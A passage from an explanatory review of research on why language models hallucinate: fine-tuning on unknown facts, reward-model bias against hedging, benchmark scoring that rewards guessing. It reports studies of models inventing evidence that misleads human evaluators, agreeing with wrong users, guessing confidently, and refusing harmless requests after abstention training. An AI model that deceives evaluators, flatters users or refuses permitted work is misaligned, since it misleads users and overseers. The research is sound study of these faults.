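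Average precision is a better measure of whether a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is high when the right answers rank above the wrong ones in confidence. R-Tuning raised LLaMA-13B's average precision from 51.9% to 68.9% on a multiple-choice exam, but only from 94.0% to 94.4% on a set of factual questions.

Gekhman and colleagues also changed the target answer to "I don't know" for every unknown question in their half-and-half training set. With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered 36% of all questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, compared with 43% and 57% for the model trained on true answers. The change removed more than half of the errors but lowered accuracy by seven points.

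An experiment like this removes answers the model can't support and adds examples of abstaining, so either change could be responsible for the improvement.

### Rewriting the data to fit the model

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two, and it uses ordinary instructions instead of trivia. It starts from 3,468 conversation openings in Open Assistant, a public collection of prompts and answers written by volunteers. In its method, Recall Rewrite, a stronger model splits each answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each claim that requires factual knowledge. The base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. The stronger model then rewrites the original answer without the unknown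 claims or, if too little remains, replaces it with a reply saying that the model can't answer.

One original answer stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model, Qwen3-4B, gave 27% in all ten of its replies, so the method deleted the correct figure as outside the model's knowledge and kept the rest of the answer.

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Qwen3-4B on the original answers and another on the rewritten ones, then asked each for biographies of 500 people. They also tested both versions on pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions. In one of these tests, RefuNQ, the unanswerable questions are real questions with a noun replaced by something that doesn't exist.

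| Measure | Original answers | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies declined, out of 500 | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims in the biographies | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Share of claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Unanswerable RefuNQ questions declined | 51% | 79% |
| Answerable RefuNQ questions declined | 24% | 47% |

The last row is calculated from the precision and recall that Becker and colleagues report. A similar calculation shows that false claims in the biographies fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, while true claims halved. Almost all the people the model declined to write about were people the ordinary version had hallucinated about.

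The rise in declined answerable questions overstates the problem, because a small model doesn't know the answer to every answerable question. But some of the refusals were plainly needless. On a test of following instructions, the rewritten data led the model to decline 30 of 541 prompts, most of them requests for creative writing.

In a further experiment, Becker and colleagues kept 302 abstentions and 1,777 ordinary answers in the training data and changed only which factual claims those answers contained. With only known claims, the model declined 214 of the 500 biographies. With equal numbers of known and unknown claims it declined 13, and with only unknown claims it declined 4. The share of supported claims fell from 51.8% with only known claims to 39.5% with the equal mix and 39.1% with only unknown claims. So the same number of abstentions had a large effect only when the other answers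 stayed within the model's knowledge.

This experiment comes close to changing only one part of training, although answers built only from unknown claims were also shorter. It covered just one base model and one dataset. Schulman's argument also doesn't easily explain why training on half-unknown data did as much harm as training on all-unknown data. If the effect grew with the number of unknown claims, those two results should differ more.

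A rival method in the same comparison roughly isolates the effect of the unsupported claims. It deletes claims in which the base model has low confidence from the example answers and adds almost no abstention. The model trained this way declined to write 3 biographies and made 5,043 supported claims, nearly the same as with the original data, but its false claims fell by about a third. On a second test, covering a wider range of people, places and things, they fell by about a quarter. Changing the example answers alone therefore produced a sizeable reduction in false claims, though most of them remained.

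Another method replaced the human answers with the base model's own, on the theory that a model can only write what it knows. This brought no improvement. A base model's answers include guesses, so fine-tuning on them teaches the model to keep guessing, as it learned to do in pretraining.

### How far the effect reaches

Ordinary fine-tuning data can contain many facts that the model doesn't know. In the Open Assistant data, 20.6% of the claims that required factual knowledge were unknown to Qwen3-4B, and 19.3% were unknown to OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. These figures are probably somewhat high, because about a fifth of the claims Becker and colleagues removed for Qwen had drawn no contradicting answer, in some cases because the questions were too vague. A much larger model would presumably know more of the claims. Developers have also reacted to the problem.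 Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta matched the fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 to what the model had learned in pretraining.

The number of passes over the data matters too. Gekhman and colleagues found the harm mainly in long training runs, which a developer could avoid by stopping early. But Kaplan and colleagues saw accuracy on known facts start to fall after the first one or two passes, once the model began to learn the new ones. When they then trained on Alpaca's instruction data, where facts are only incidental, accuracy on held-back facts rose at first but ended 2.6 points below its starting level. Becker and colleagues found an effect on abstention with five passes, so that effect doesn't require 50 passes either.

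The harm also spreads beyond the kind of fact in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues tested models on seven types of question left out of training. For example, a model might train on where places are and be tested on who founded companies. Learning unknown facts still lowered accuracy, but the coefficient was −3.0, compared with −8.3 for question types included in training. Interference between similar facts could explain why the effect was smaller for the types left out. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a consistent earlier finding that after a model learns a new answer, it becomes more likely to produce that answer in unrelated contexts. *PRISM* (2026) describes another way the harm can spread, which Ghosal and colleagues found in 2024. Fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can make a model pay less attention to the specific subject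 of a question, so that it gives a generic answer even when it has the right one stored.

### Where helpfulness comes in

Kang and colleagues produced the habit of guessing by training models on single-letter answers and short trivia answers. Their supervised training didn't use rewards for a pleasing tone or human comparisons of answers. The fault was a mismatch between the facts in the training answers and the facts in the model, which could occur even if a developer didn't care whether its model was helpful. A demand for helpfulness can still make the mismatch worse. If a developer asks writers for detailed answers, each answer will contain more facts, and the model will probably lack some of them.

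Schulman thought that fine-tuning could teach a model how to express uncertainty but not when, since the people who write the training examples don't know what the model knows. He expected reinforcement learning to teach it where its knowledge ends. But he also said that the human feedback then in use rewarded "what's convincing, what sounds right". Such feedback could reward confident guesses.

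## The case that models learn to please people with confident answers

Schulman's remark that human feedback rewards "what sounds right" is the core of the people-pleasing explanation. According to this explanation, people who compare answers without checking every fact favour the ones that look complete and confident, the reward model learns to score such answers higher, and training against the reward model teaches the language model to guess.

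None of these steps requires the model to want to please anyone. If confident answers scored well in training, the assistant will keep giving them, even to a user who would prefer "I don't know". So the explanation is consistent with the case of DeepSeek-V3, which invented birthdays after being told to answer only if it knew.

### What people choose when they compare answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) write in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that much of the feedback used to train and rank models comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend only a minute on each comparison. Their experiment suggests that more effort has limited benefit. They hired 35 native English speakers with experience of reading and question-answering tasks. Each evaluator saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and a small model's choice with an argument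 for it. Evaluators earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one. With three minutes per question, they still misjudged 41% to 43% of the answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

People who can't check an answer have to judge it by how it looks. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested whether people favour confident wording by examining four collections of comparisons that developers had used to train an open reward model. Hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. But expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. People liked plain statements best, mildly disliked hedging, and did not favour expressions of certainty.

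This is weaker evidence than the usual account suggests. The differences are small, and one of the four collections is synthetic. Hedged answers may also have lost because they were worse, since writers and models hedge more when they know less. A hedged answer is still an answer, so the data don't show how people would rate a bare "I don't know".

A mild dislike of hedging could still do harm, even if it only led training to remove hedges, because readers take a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an assistant's answers to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on nearly 90% of the answers that began with an expression of certainty, and on a similar share of those with plain openings such as "The answer is". When an answer opened with a hedge, they chose to look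 it up about 90% of the time.

### How the preference gets into the reward model

A reward model gives each answer a score, R. Developers usually train it by treating the difference between two scores as a prediction of which answer people will choose:

P(people choose answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made more probable. Nothing in the formula refers to truth.

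Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, on answers to questions about capital cities that differed in how confidently they were phrased. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers with an expression of certainty 0.82, and hedged answers −1.86. The order matches the human comparisons, but under the formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged answers predicts that people would choose the plain answer more than 99% of the time. In the human data, plain texts won only slightly more often than they lost. Those texts also differed in many other ways, so the contrast doesn't prove that the reward model favors plain answers more strongly than people do.

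Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated the effect of confidence by using reward models to score the same answer twice. They added "Confidence:" and a number from 7 to 10 to one copy, and a number from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy the better score. This held for both answers people had chosen and answers they had rejected, so the models were rewarding confidence regardless of the answer's quality.

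Newer reward models have the same fault. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the OpenAssistant model and four others at or near the top of the field by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. A good reward model should score a plain right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong answer lowest. All five usually scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged wrong one. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models, scored the hedged wrong answer higher in only 0.7% of mathematics questions and at most 10% of questions on the other tests. The OpenAssistant model did so in 27% to 39% of questions, depending on the test. Only a model from the Allen Institute for AI scored the hedged wrong answer higher more than half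 the time on any test, at 63% on one trivia test, and it usually scored the plain wrong answer higher on the other three.

The penalty for hedging was also large enough to outweigh correctness. On average, the reward models chose the right answer over an unhedged wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often when the right answer was hedged. On mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B chose the hedged right answer only 26.5% of the time.

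Of the five models, only the oldest, OpenAssistant, showed the human preference for complete answers. It picked the right solution to a school mathematics problem over a wrong one 49.5% of the time, which is no better than chance, but 83.7% of the time when Fein and colleagues padded the right solution to nearly three times its length. The four newer models had the opposite bias, and padding reduced their accuracy from between 75% and 85% to between 56% and 71%. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected. The newer models were still biased against hedging, and on most of the tests this bias was stronger than in the OpenAssistant model.

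A reward model's penalty for hedging would be easy to remove. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over plain ones, took the difference between the two averages, and deleted that component whenever the model scored an answer. The average penalty for hedging fell to roughly zero in every model, and accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. They didn't train any assistants, so their results don't show whether an assistant trained with the corrected reward model would produce fewer falsehoods.

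### What the assistant learns from the reward model

Even a weak preference can have a large effect once training optimises for it. Developers usually penalise the assistant for drifting too far from the model they started with. If β is the strength of that penalty, then an assistant trained all the way to the optimum gives each answer with a probability proportional to

(old probability) × e^(R/β)

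Suppose people choose a plain answer over a hedged one 52% of the time, and a reward model learns this preference exactly. The formula for human choices then gives a score difference of 0.08. If β is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the plain answer by e^1.6, or about 5. A model that used to hedge half its answers would then hedge about 17% of them. Real training stops short of the optimum, and the result depends heavily on β, but the small size of the bias in human comparisons is not a strong objection to the explanation.

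Two studies found some evidence of such a shift in real models. Zhou and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models to express their confidence. The base model and the fine-tuned one hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the version trained with RLHF did the reverse. Leng and colleagues asked two pairs of open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. The versions with preference training gave mostly high scores, while those without it used a wide range.

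However, higher stated confidence isn't necessarily worse calibrated. In Leng and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B, calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) fell after ordinary RLHF in 9 of 12 comparisons, although they write that ordinary RLHF worsened calibration. The model also became more accurate on many of the tests, so more of its confidence was justified. Results for the second model, Mistral 7B, were mixed, and most of the changes were tiny.

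A better experiment in the same work changes only the reward model. Leng and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3 8B, using some prompts that asked for a confidence score. One version used the ordinary reward model, and the other used a corrected one trained to score high confidence above low confidence on good answers and the reverse on bad ones. When the two versions answered directly, without reasoning first, the one trained with the corrected reward model had a lower calibration error on all six tests. Its error was 0.40 instead of 0.55 on a test of common misconceptions and 0.12 instead of 0.22 on common-sense questions, with accuracy about the same or better.

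So the reward model's bias does cause overconfidence, at least in the confidence scores a model attaches to its answers. Under the ordinary reward model, those scores were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, since right answers scored higher only about half the time. The corrected reward model lowered the assistant's confidence overall, but only raised that rate to 61% at most. A wrong answer marked "3 out of 10" is not a hallucination in Yona and colleagues' sense. But both versions of the assistant still answered every question, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the same correction would make a model abstain.

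### More convincing without being more correct

Wen and colleagues had model outputs from before and after RLHF judged by people who didn't know which was which. They trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages, once with a reward model built from human judgements on this task and once with a general one built from votes on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers. They also trained a coding model to solve programming problems, but had too few human judgements of code to build a reward model. Their evaluators mostly checked programs by writing simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

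| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they had not become lazier. With the task-specific reward model, their overall error rate on the questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

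Some of the persuasion was ordinary hallucination. The question-answering model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but RLHF made the fabrications more effective. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with an invented quotation full of economic figures, and an evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree.

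Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. Since only the reward differed, this is good evidence that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the errors more convincing.

The experiment is less relevant to hallucination than its title suggests. The model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it, so it could not abstain. The result for programs also fits the scoring explanation about as well as the people-pleasing one, because the model was rewarded simply for passing two tests, which can miss errors. The models were small and are now old. The results show that preference training can make falsehoods harder to detect, but not that it makes them more frequent.

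### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of the truth. If preference training teaches models to say what people like to hear, it should produce both sycophancy and confident guesses. Showing that both come from this training would strengthen the people-pleasing explanation.

Fein and colleagues tested their five reward models for this too. They took questions where a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The table shows how often each reward model then favoured the user's wrong answer, next to its penalty for hedging.

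| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) | Agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | 63% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 58% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 43% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 24% |

Both faults are present in every model, but models with more of one don't always have more of the other. The OpenAssistant model had the smallest penalty for hedging and the most agreement with wrong users, though it was also poor at judging the questions, so its accuracy had less room to fall. Deleting a single component of the activations removed the penalty for hedging, but the same technique couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other harm.

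Five models are too few to be sure, but these results look more like two separate faults learned from similar data than one general tendency to please. If so, a developer could fix one fault without fixing the other.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by examining the assistants' internals. They argue that hallucination and sycophancy both come from over-compliance, the tendency to sacrifice truth or safety to satisfy a request, and that a tiny set of neurons drives this tendency. Neurons here are the many small units in each layer of a model whose outputs add up to the layer's result.

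To find these neurons, the researchers asked a model trivia questions ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that it got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without ever declining to answer. Then they located the words in each reply that contained the answer itself, such as a name, and measured how much every neuron contributed at that point:

contribution of neuron j = ‖hⱼ‖ / ‖h‖

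Here h is the layer's total output, hⱼ is the part from neuron j, and the bars denote the length of a vector. Gao and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict from these contributions whether an answer was false. The training penalised the classifier for every neuron it relied on, so most neurons ended up with a weight of zero. They call the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons, and these made up at most 0.035% of the neurons in any of the six models.

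The next table gives the percentage of new answers that the classifier sorted correctly into true and false. The numbers in brackets are the results for a classifier using the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | General trivia | Search-engine questions | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
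| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The classifier did better with H-Neurons than with random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and it transferred from trivia to biomedical questions, which were not in its training data. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B's answers about invented entities, such as a medicine with a made-up name, where the classifier was right 43.1% of the time with H-Neurons and 50.6% with random neurons. This exception is awkward because a confident answer about something that doesn't exist is an especially clear case of hallucination. Random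 neurons also did surprisingly well in some comparisons, which suggests that information about errors is spread widely through the models rather than confined to a few neurons.

To test whether the neurons cause errors or only predict them, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the models were answering. As the factor rose, the models more often accepted false premises (describing a cat's feathers, for example), repeated fabricated information from the prompt, and abandoned a right answer when the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Reducing the activations generally had the opposite effect.

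Compliance rose gradually and unevenly. Gao and colleagues report an average slope of about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If this means percentage points per unit of the factor, compliance rose by about 7 to 9 points over the whole range. As the factor increased, Gemma-3-4B gave way to the user's doubts more often at first and then less often.

In the test with fabricated information, the prompt asked the model to answer from the supplied text, so repeating the fabrication was arguably correct rather than a fault. Gao and colleagues also compared H-Neurons with random neurons only when predicting errors, not when amplifying them, so it is hard to know how much of the amplification effect is specific to H-Neurons. They concede that simply turning these neurons up or down isn't enough to control hallucination while keeping a model useful.

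### Whether the tendency comes before the training

If preference training created over-compliance, the neurons responsible for it should acquire their role during post-training. Gao and colleagues tested this by applying each classifier, without retraining, to the assistant's base model. They measured how often the classifier scored a false answer higher than a true one, which would happen half the time by chance. It did better than chance for all six base models on all three sets of real questions. For the two Mistral models, it scored the false answer higher more than 86% of the time on general trivia.

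Gao and colleagues also measured how much post-training had changed each neuron's weights, ranking neurons from 0 for the largest change to 1 for the smallest, so an average neuron would rank at 0.5. The H-Neurons ranked at about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and averaged above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models. In most of the models, post-training had altered these neurons less than others. The researchers conclude that H-Neurons originate in pretraining, and they cite Kalai and colleagues' theory in support.

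The evidence supports the narrower claim that a signal distinguishing wrong answers from right ones exists before post-training. In the base models, the researchers tested whether the neurons predicted wrong answers, but didn't amplify them to see whether the models would accept more false premises or give way to more objections. The signal could simply be uncertainty. Kang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments had already pointed to an internal signal of familiarity, which could lead to guessing or to abstention depending on the training examples.

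The way Gao and colleagues selected the neurons makes this reading more plausible. They compared right answers with wrong ones and left out every question the model had declined to answer. Their classifier therefore never had to distinguish guessing from abstaining, the difference that over-compliance is supposed to explain.

Uncertainty could also explain much of the effect of amplifying the neurons. A person who becomes less sure of her memory is more likely to accept the premise of a question, trust a document in front of her, or back down when someone objects. A model with an artificially strong signal of uncertainty might do the same without any general tendency to comply. Uncertainty explains less well why amplification also tended to make models comply with harmful requests, since being unsure of a fact is no reason to comply with such a request.

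Both readings are consistent with the stability of the weights, because a neuron's effect depends on the parts of the model that use its output, and post-training may have changed those parts. Pretraining could have created the signal of uncertainty, and preference training could then have taught the rest of the model to respond to it with a confident answer.

Amplifying the same neurons in the base models would help to separate these possibilities. If base models also began to accept false premises, over-compliance would predate any training for helpfulness, and preference training could at most have strengthened it. A second experiment could take questions that a model can't answer and compare those on which it guesses with those on which it abstains. Neurons that distinguished between these groups would be more likely to reflect a tendency to comply than neurons that distinguish right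 answers from wrong ones.

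## The case that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Preference training can teach a model to guess only if the people or reward models comparing answers rate confident ones higher. The scoring explanation doesn't need that assumption. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply, a model will score higher on average by guessing than by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the tests developers use to compare models are scored this way, and that this is why models still hallucinate after post-training.

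### Why abstaining never wins

The proof assumes that a question has a finite number of possible replies, some of which are abstentions. The grader scores every reply 1 or 0. Abstentions always get 0, and at least one other reply gets 1. The model isn't given these scores, so it assigns each reply a probability of being right.

At least one of the possible replies other than abstentions must be right, so their probabilities of being right add up to at least 1. At least one of these replies therefore has a probability above zero. Its expected score equals that probability, while the expected score of an abstention is 0. The reply with the highest expected score is therefore never an abstention, even when every reply is unlikely to be right.

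Right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing even when few guesses are correct. A model that picks a date at random for 1,000 unknown birthdays will get two or three right and make more than 990 false statements, but it still scores higher than a model that abstains every time.

The proof assumes that abstaining always counts as wrong, which isn't true of every test. In one question from the Bias Benchmark for QA, for example, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the model is asked which of them probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that this can't be known, so a model that declines to pick one gets the point. Scoring with ones and zeros can therefore reward abstention when the answer key lists it as correct.

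### What a penalty for errors changes

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that is right with probability p can expect to score

p − (1 − p)L

by answering. This is above zero only when p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if p is greater than the threshold

t = L/(1 + L)

For each of four penalties, the table shows the threshold and the score a model can expect if it answers when it is 60% likely to be right.

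| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Confidence threshold (t) | Expected score from answering at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.0 |

OpenAI's 2025 preprint pairs the 0.75 threshold with a penalty of 2, but this is a misprint. Its formula for the penalty is t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold, which gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

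A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention and 0 for an error. If a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0.75, answering gives a higher expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. The same arithmetic applies when the score is a training reward. *TIAR* (2026) points out that a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error fixes the threshold at 50%.

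Even a very small penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. If each wrong answer loses L points, then on OpenAI's SimpleQA results o4-mini would score 24 − 75L per hundred questions and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 26L. These scores are equal when L is about 0.04, and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher if the penalty is any larger.

### Ten benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks score the answer "I don't know". They chose the benchmarks from four leaderboards as they stood in mid-2025: the main leaderboard of Stanford's HELM project, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of the ten give no credit for abstaining, including tests of multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (Omni-MATH) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench).

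The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign a 3 or 4 to replies that don't help the user solve the problem, and a 5 or 6 to fair replies with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a made-up answer.

Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, for instance to decide whether 1.5 and 3/2 are the same answer. These graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, which slightly increases the reward for bluffing.

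The count of nine out of ten somewhat overstates the problem. One of the nine, IFEval, tests whether a model can follow instructions such as writing a summary without commas, and a model has little reason to abstain from that. GPQA's questions come with a list of options that doesn't include "I don't know", so a sensible person would choose the most likely one. These tests reward guessing, but it isn't obvious that a model trained to do well on them would invent a meaning for PGGB.

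The survey also shows only how benchmarks were scored when it was done in 2025. The main index of AA-Omniscience, which appeared later that year, in effect deducts one point for each wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" with the same rule.

### Stating the rule in the question

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested how the scoring rule affects whether a simple remedy for hallucination looks worthwhile. They put SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With the remedy, each model answers a question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

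The researchers ran each model with and without this check, first on the plain questions and then with the scoring rule added to each question. The table gives the results without the check, then with it. Each error rate is the accuracy minus the reported score at a penalty of 1.

| Model | Right, plain question | Wrong, plain question | Score at L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
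| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. But it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, the check improved every model's score.

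Most of that reversal comes from the penalty itself, not from stating it in the question. When the researchers scored answers to the plain questions with the same penalty, the check raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52, about the same gain. Stating the rule also made the models more careful even without the check. Grok's unchecked score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question included the rule.

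Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helps when the stated penalty is zero. But in that condition they replaced the check with a procedure that picks the better of two answers and never abstains, so this result has no bearing on abstention.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. They generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Guessing therefore looks more like a habit from training that instructions can weaken than just a sensible response to the test. A model responding sensibly would have largely stopped guessing at such high penalties.

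In a second comparison, which complicates the first, Kalai and colleagues reran SimpleQA on o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. They first asked the questions alone, then added an instruction to make a best guess because only right answers would count.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
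| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

GPT-5-mini is less accurate than o4-mini on the plain questions but more accurate when both have to guess, so its lower accuracy came from declining to answer, not from knowing less. Declining was mostly the right choice. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every hundred but got only about 6 more right, a success rate of roughly 9%. At that rate, guessing would be justified only if the penalty for an error were less than a tenth of a point.

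This also counts against Kalai and colleagues' claim that current scoring leaves models "always in exam mode". GPT-5-mini guessed when told it was taking an exam and mostly abstained when it wasn't told. If a model can learn that difference, right-or-wrong benchmarks need not make it guess outside exams.

The researchers acknowledge that a stated rule has a drawback, since real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be before it answers. Someone who asks what PGGB stands for doesn't add that a wrong answer will lose three points. A model could follow stated thresholds very well and still choose a bad threshold when the user doesn't state one.

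### From leaderboards to training

None of this involved training a model. The argument shows that a developer who ranks models by accuracy has a reason to prefer the ones that guess. Developers must also act on that reason for the argument to explain why actual assistants hallucinate.

Kalai and colleagues write that "scores are effectively optimized throughout LLM development", including in the choice of data and algorithms. They don't measure this optimization. Their evidence is that developers publish the scores, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI makes a weaker claim in its blog post on the preprint, granting that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but saying that they motivate developers to build models that guess.

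GPT-5-mini doesn't fit the leaderboard version of the argument well. OpenAI released it even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so accuracy evidently didn't decide whether it was released. Three of the four researchers have also worked at OpenAI, and they assign much of the responsibility to benchmarks the whole industry shares, and less to any one company's training.

Scoring can also affect a model much more directly when a developer uses an answer key as the training reward. In one common method, the model tries each question several times, and training makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose a model tries a question eight times, abstaining six times and guessing twice, and one guess is right. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the average reward is 1/8. The right guess is 7/8 above average,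 and the wrong guess and all six abstentions are 1/8 below it. Training therefore makes the right answer more likely and abstaining less likely.

If all eight attempts at a question fail, every reply scores 0, which is also the average, so the model learns nothing from that question. The pressure to answer therefore comes only from questions the model sometimes gets right. Training can affect how the model responds to questions it can never get right, such as a private person's birthday, only if the habit of guessing carries over from the questions it sometimes gets right. The proof that guessing is the best strategy doesn't show that this will happen.

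### Training on an answer key

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing. They used a right-or-wrong reward to train four small open models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

They then gave the models three sets of questions that have no answer. Two sets contained math problems with information missing or altered, and the third contained factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. They report that abstention fell for all four models on every set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. After training, the abstention rate was below 10% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model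 and question set.

Two of the four models were base models, which hadn't been through preference training, and the reward came from an answer key. Human preference for confident answers therefore can't easily explain the result. This result is the clearest evidence that right-or-wrong scoring can suppress abstention by itself.

The size of the effect is harder to judge. On average, the models initially abstained on at most about 20% of the unanswerable questions, so their abstention rate had little room to fall. Shi and colleagues also counted a reply as an abstention only if the exact words "I don't know" appeared in the final-answer box. If a model's reasoning identified the missing information but the box contained a number, the reply counted as an answer. And most of the questions lacked information that nobody could supply, whereas the PGGB question has an answer that the assistants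 didn't know.

The models in the same experiment may also have stopped abstaining because every training problem had an answer, so abstaining was never right. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones and gave the point for "I don't know", three of the four models began abstaining again. The reward was still 1 or 0, so the problem was that abstaining had never earned anything, not that the scale was coarse. Even with the new mixture, a guess still does better than "I don't know" on a problem that has an answer but is too hard for the model.

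Later work mostly builds on this finding. *KARL* (2026) says that standard training on checkable answers tends to increase confidence and make abstention less likely, but it cites 2025 studies for this. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers can trade accuracy against wrong answers by adjusting the reward for abstaining, as the threshold formula predicts.

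### Reasoning models

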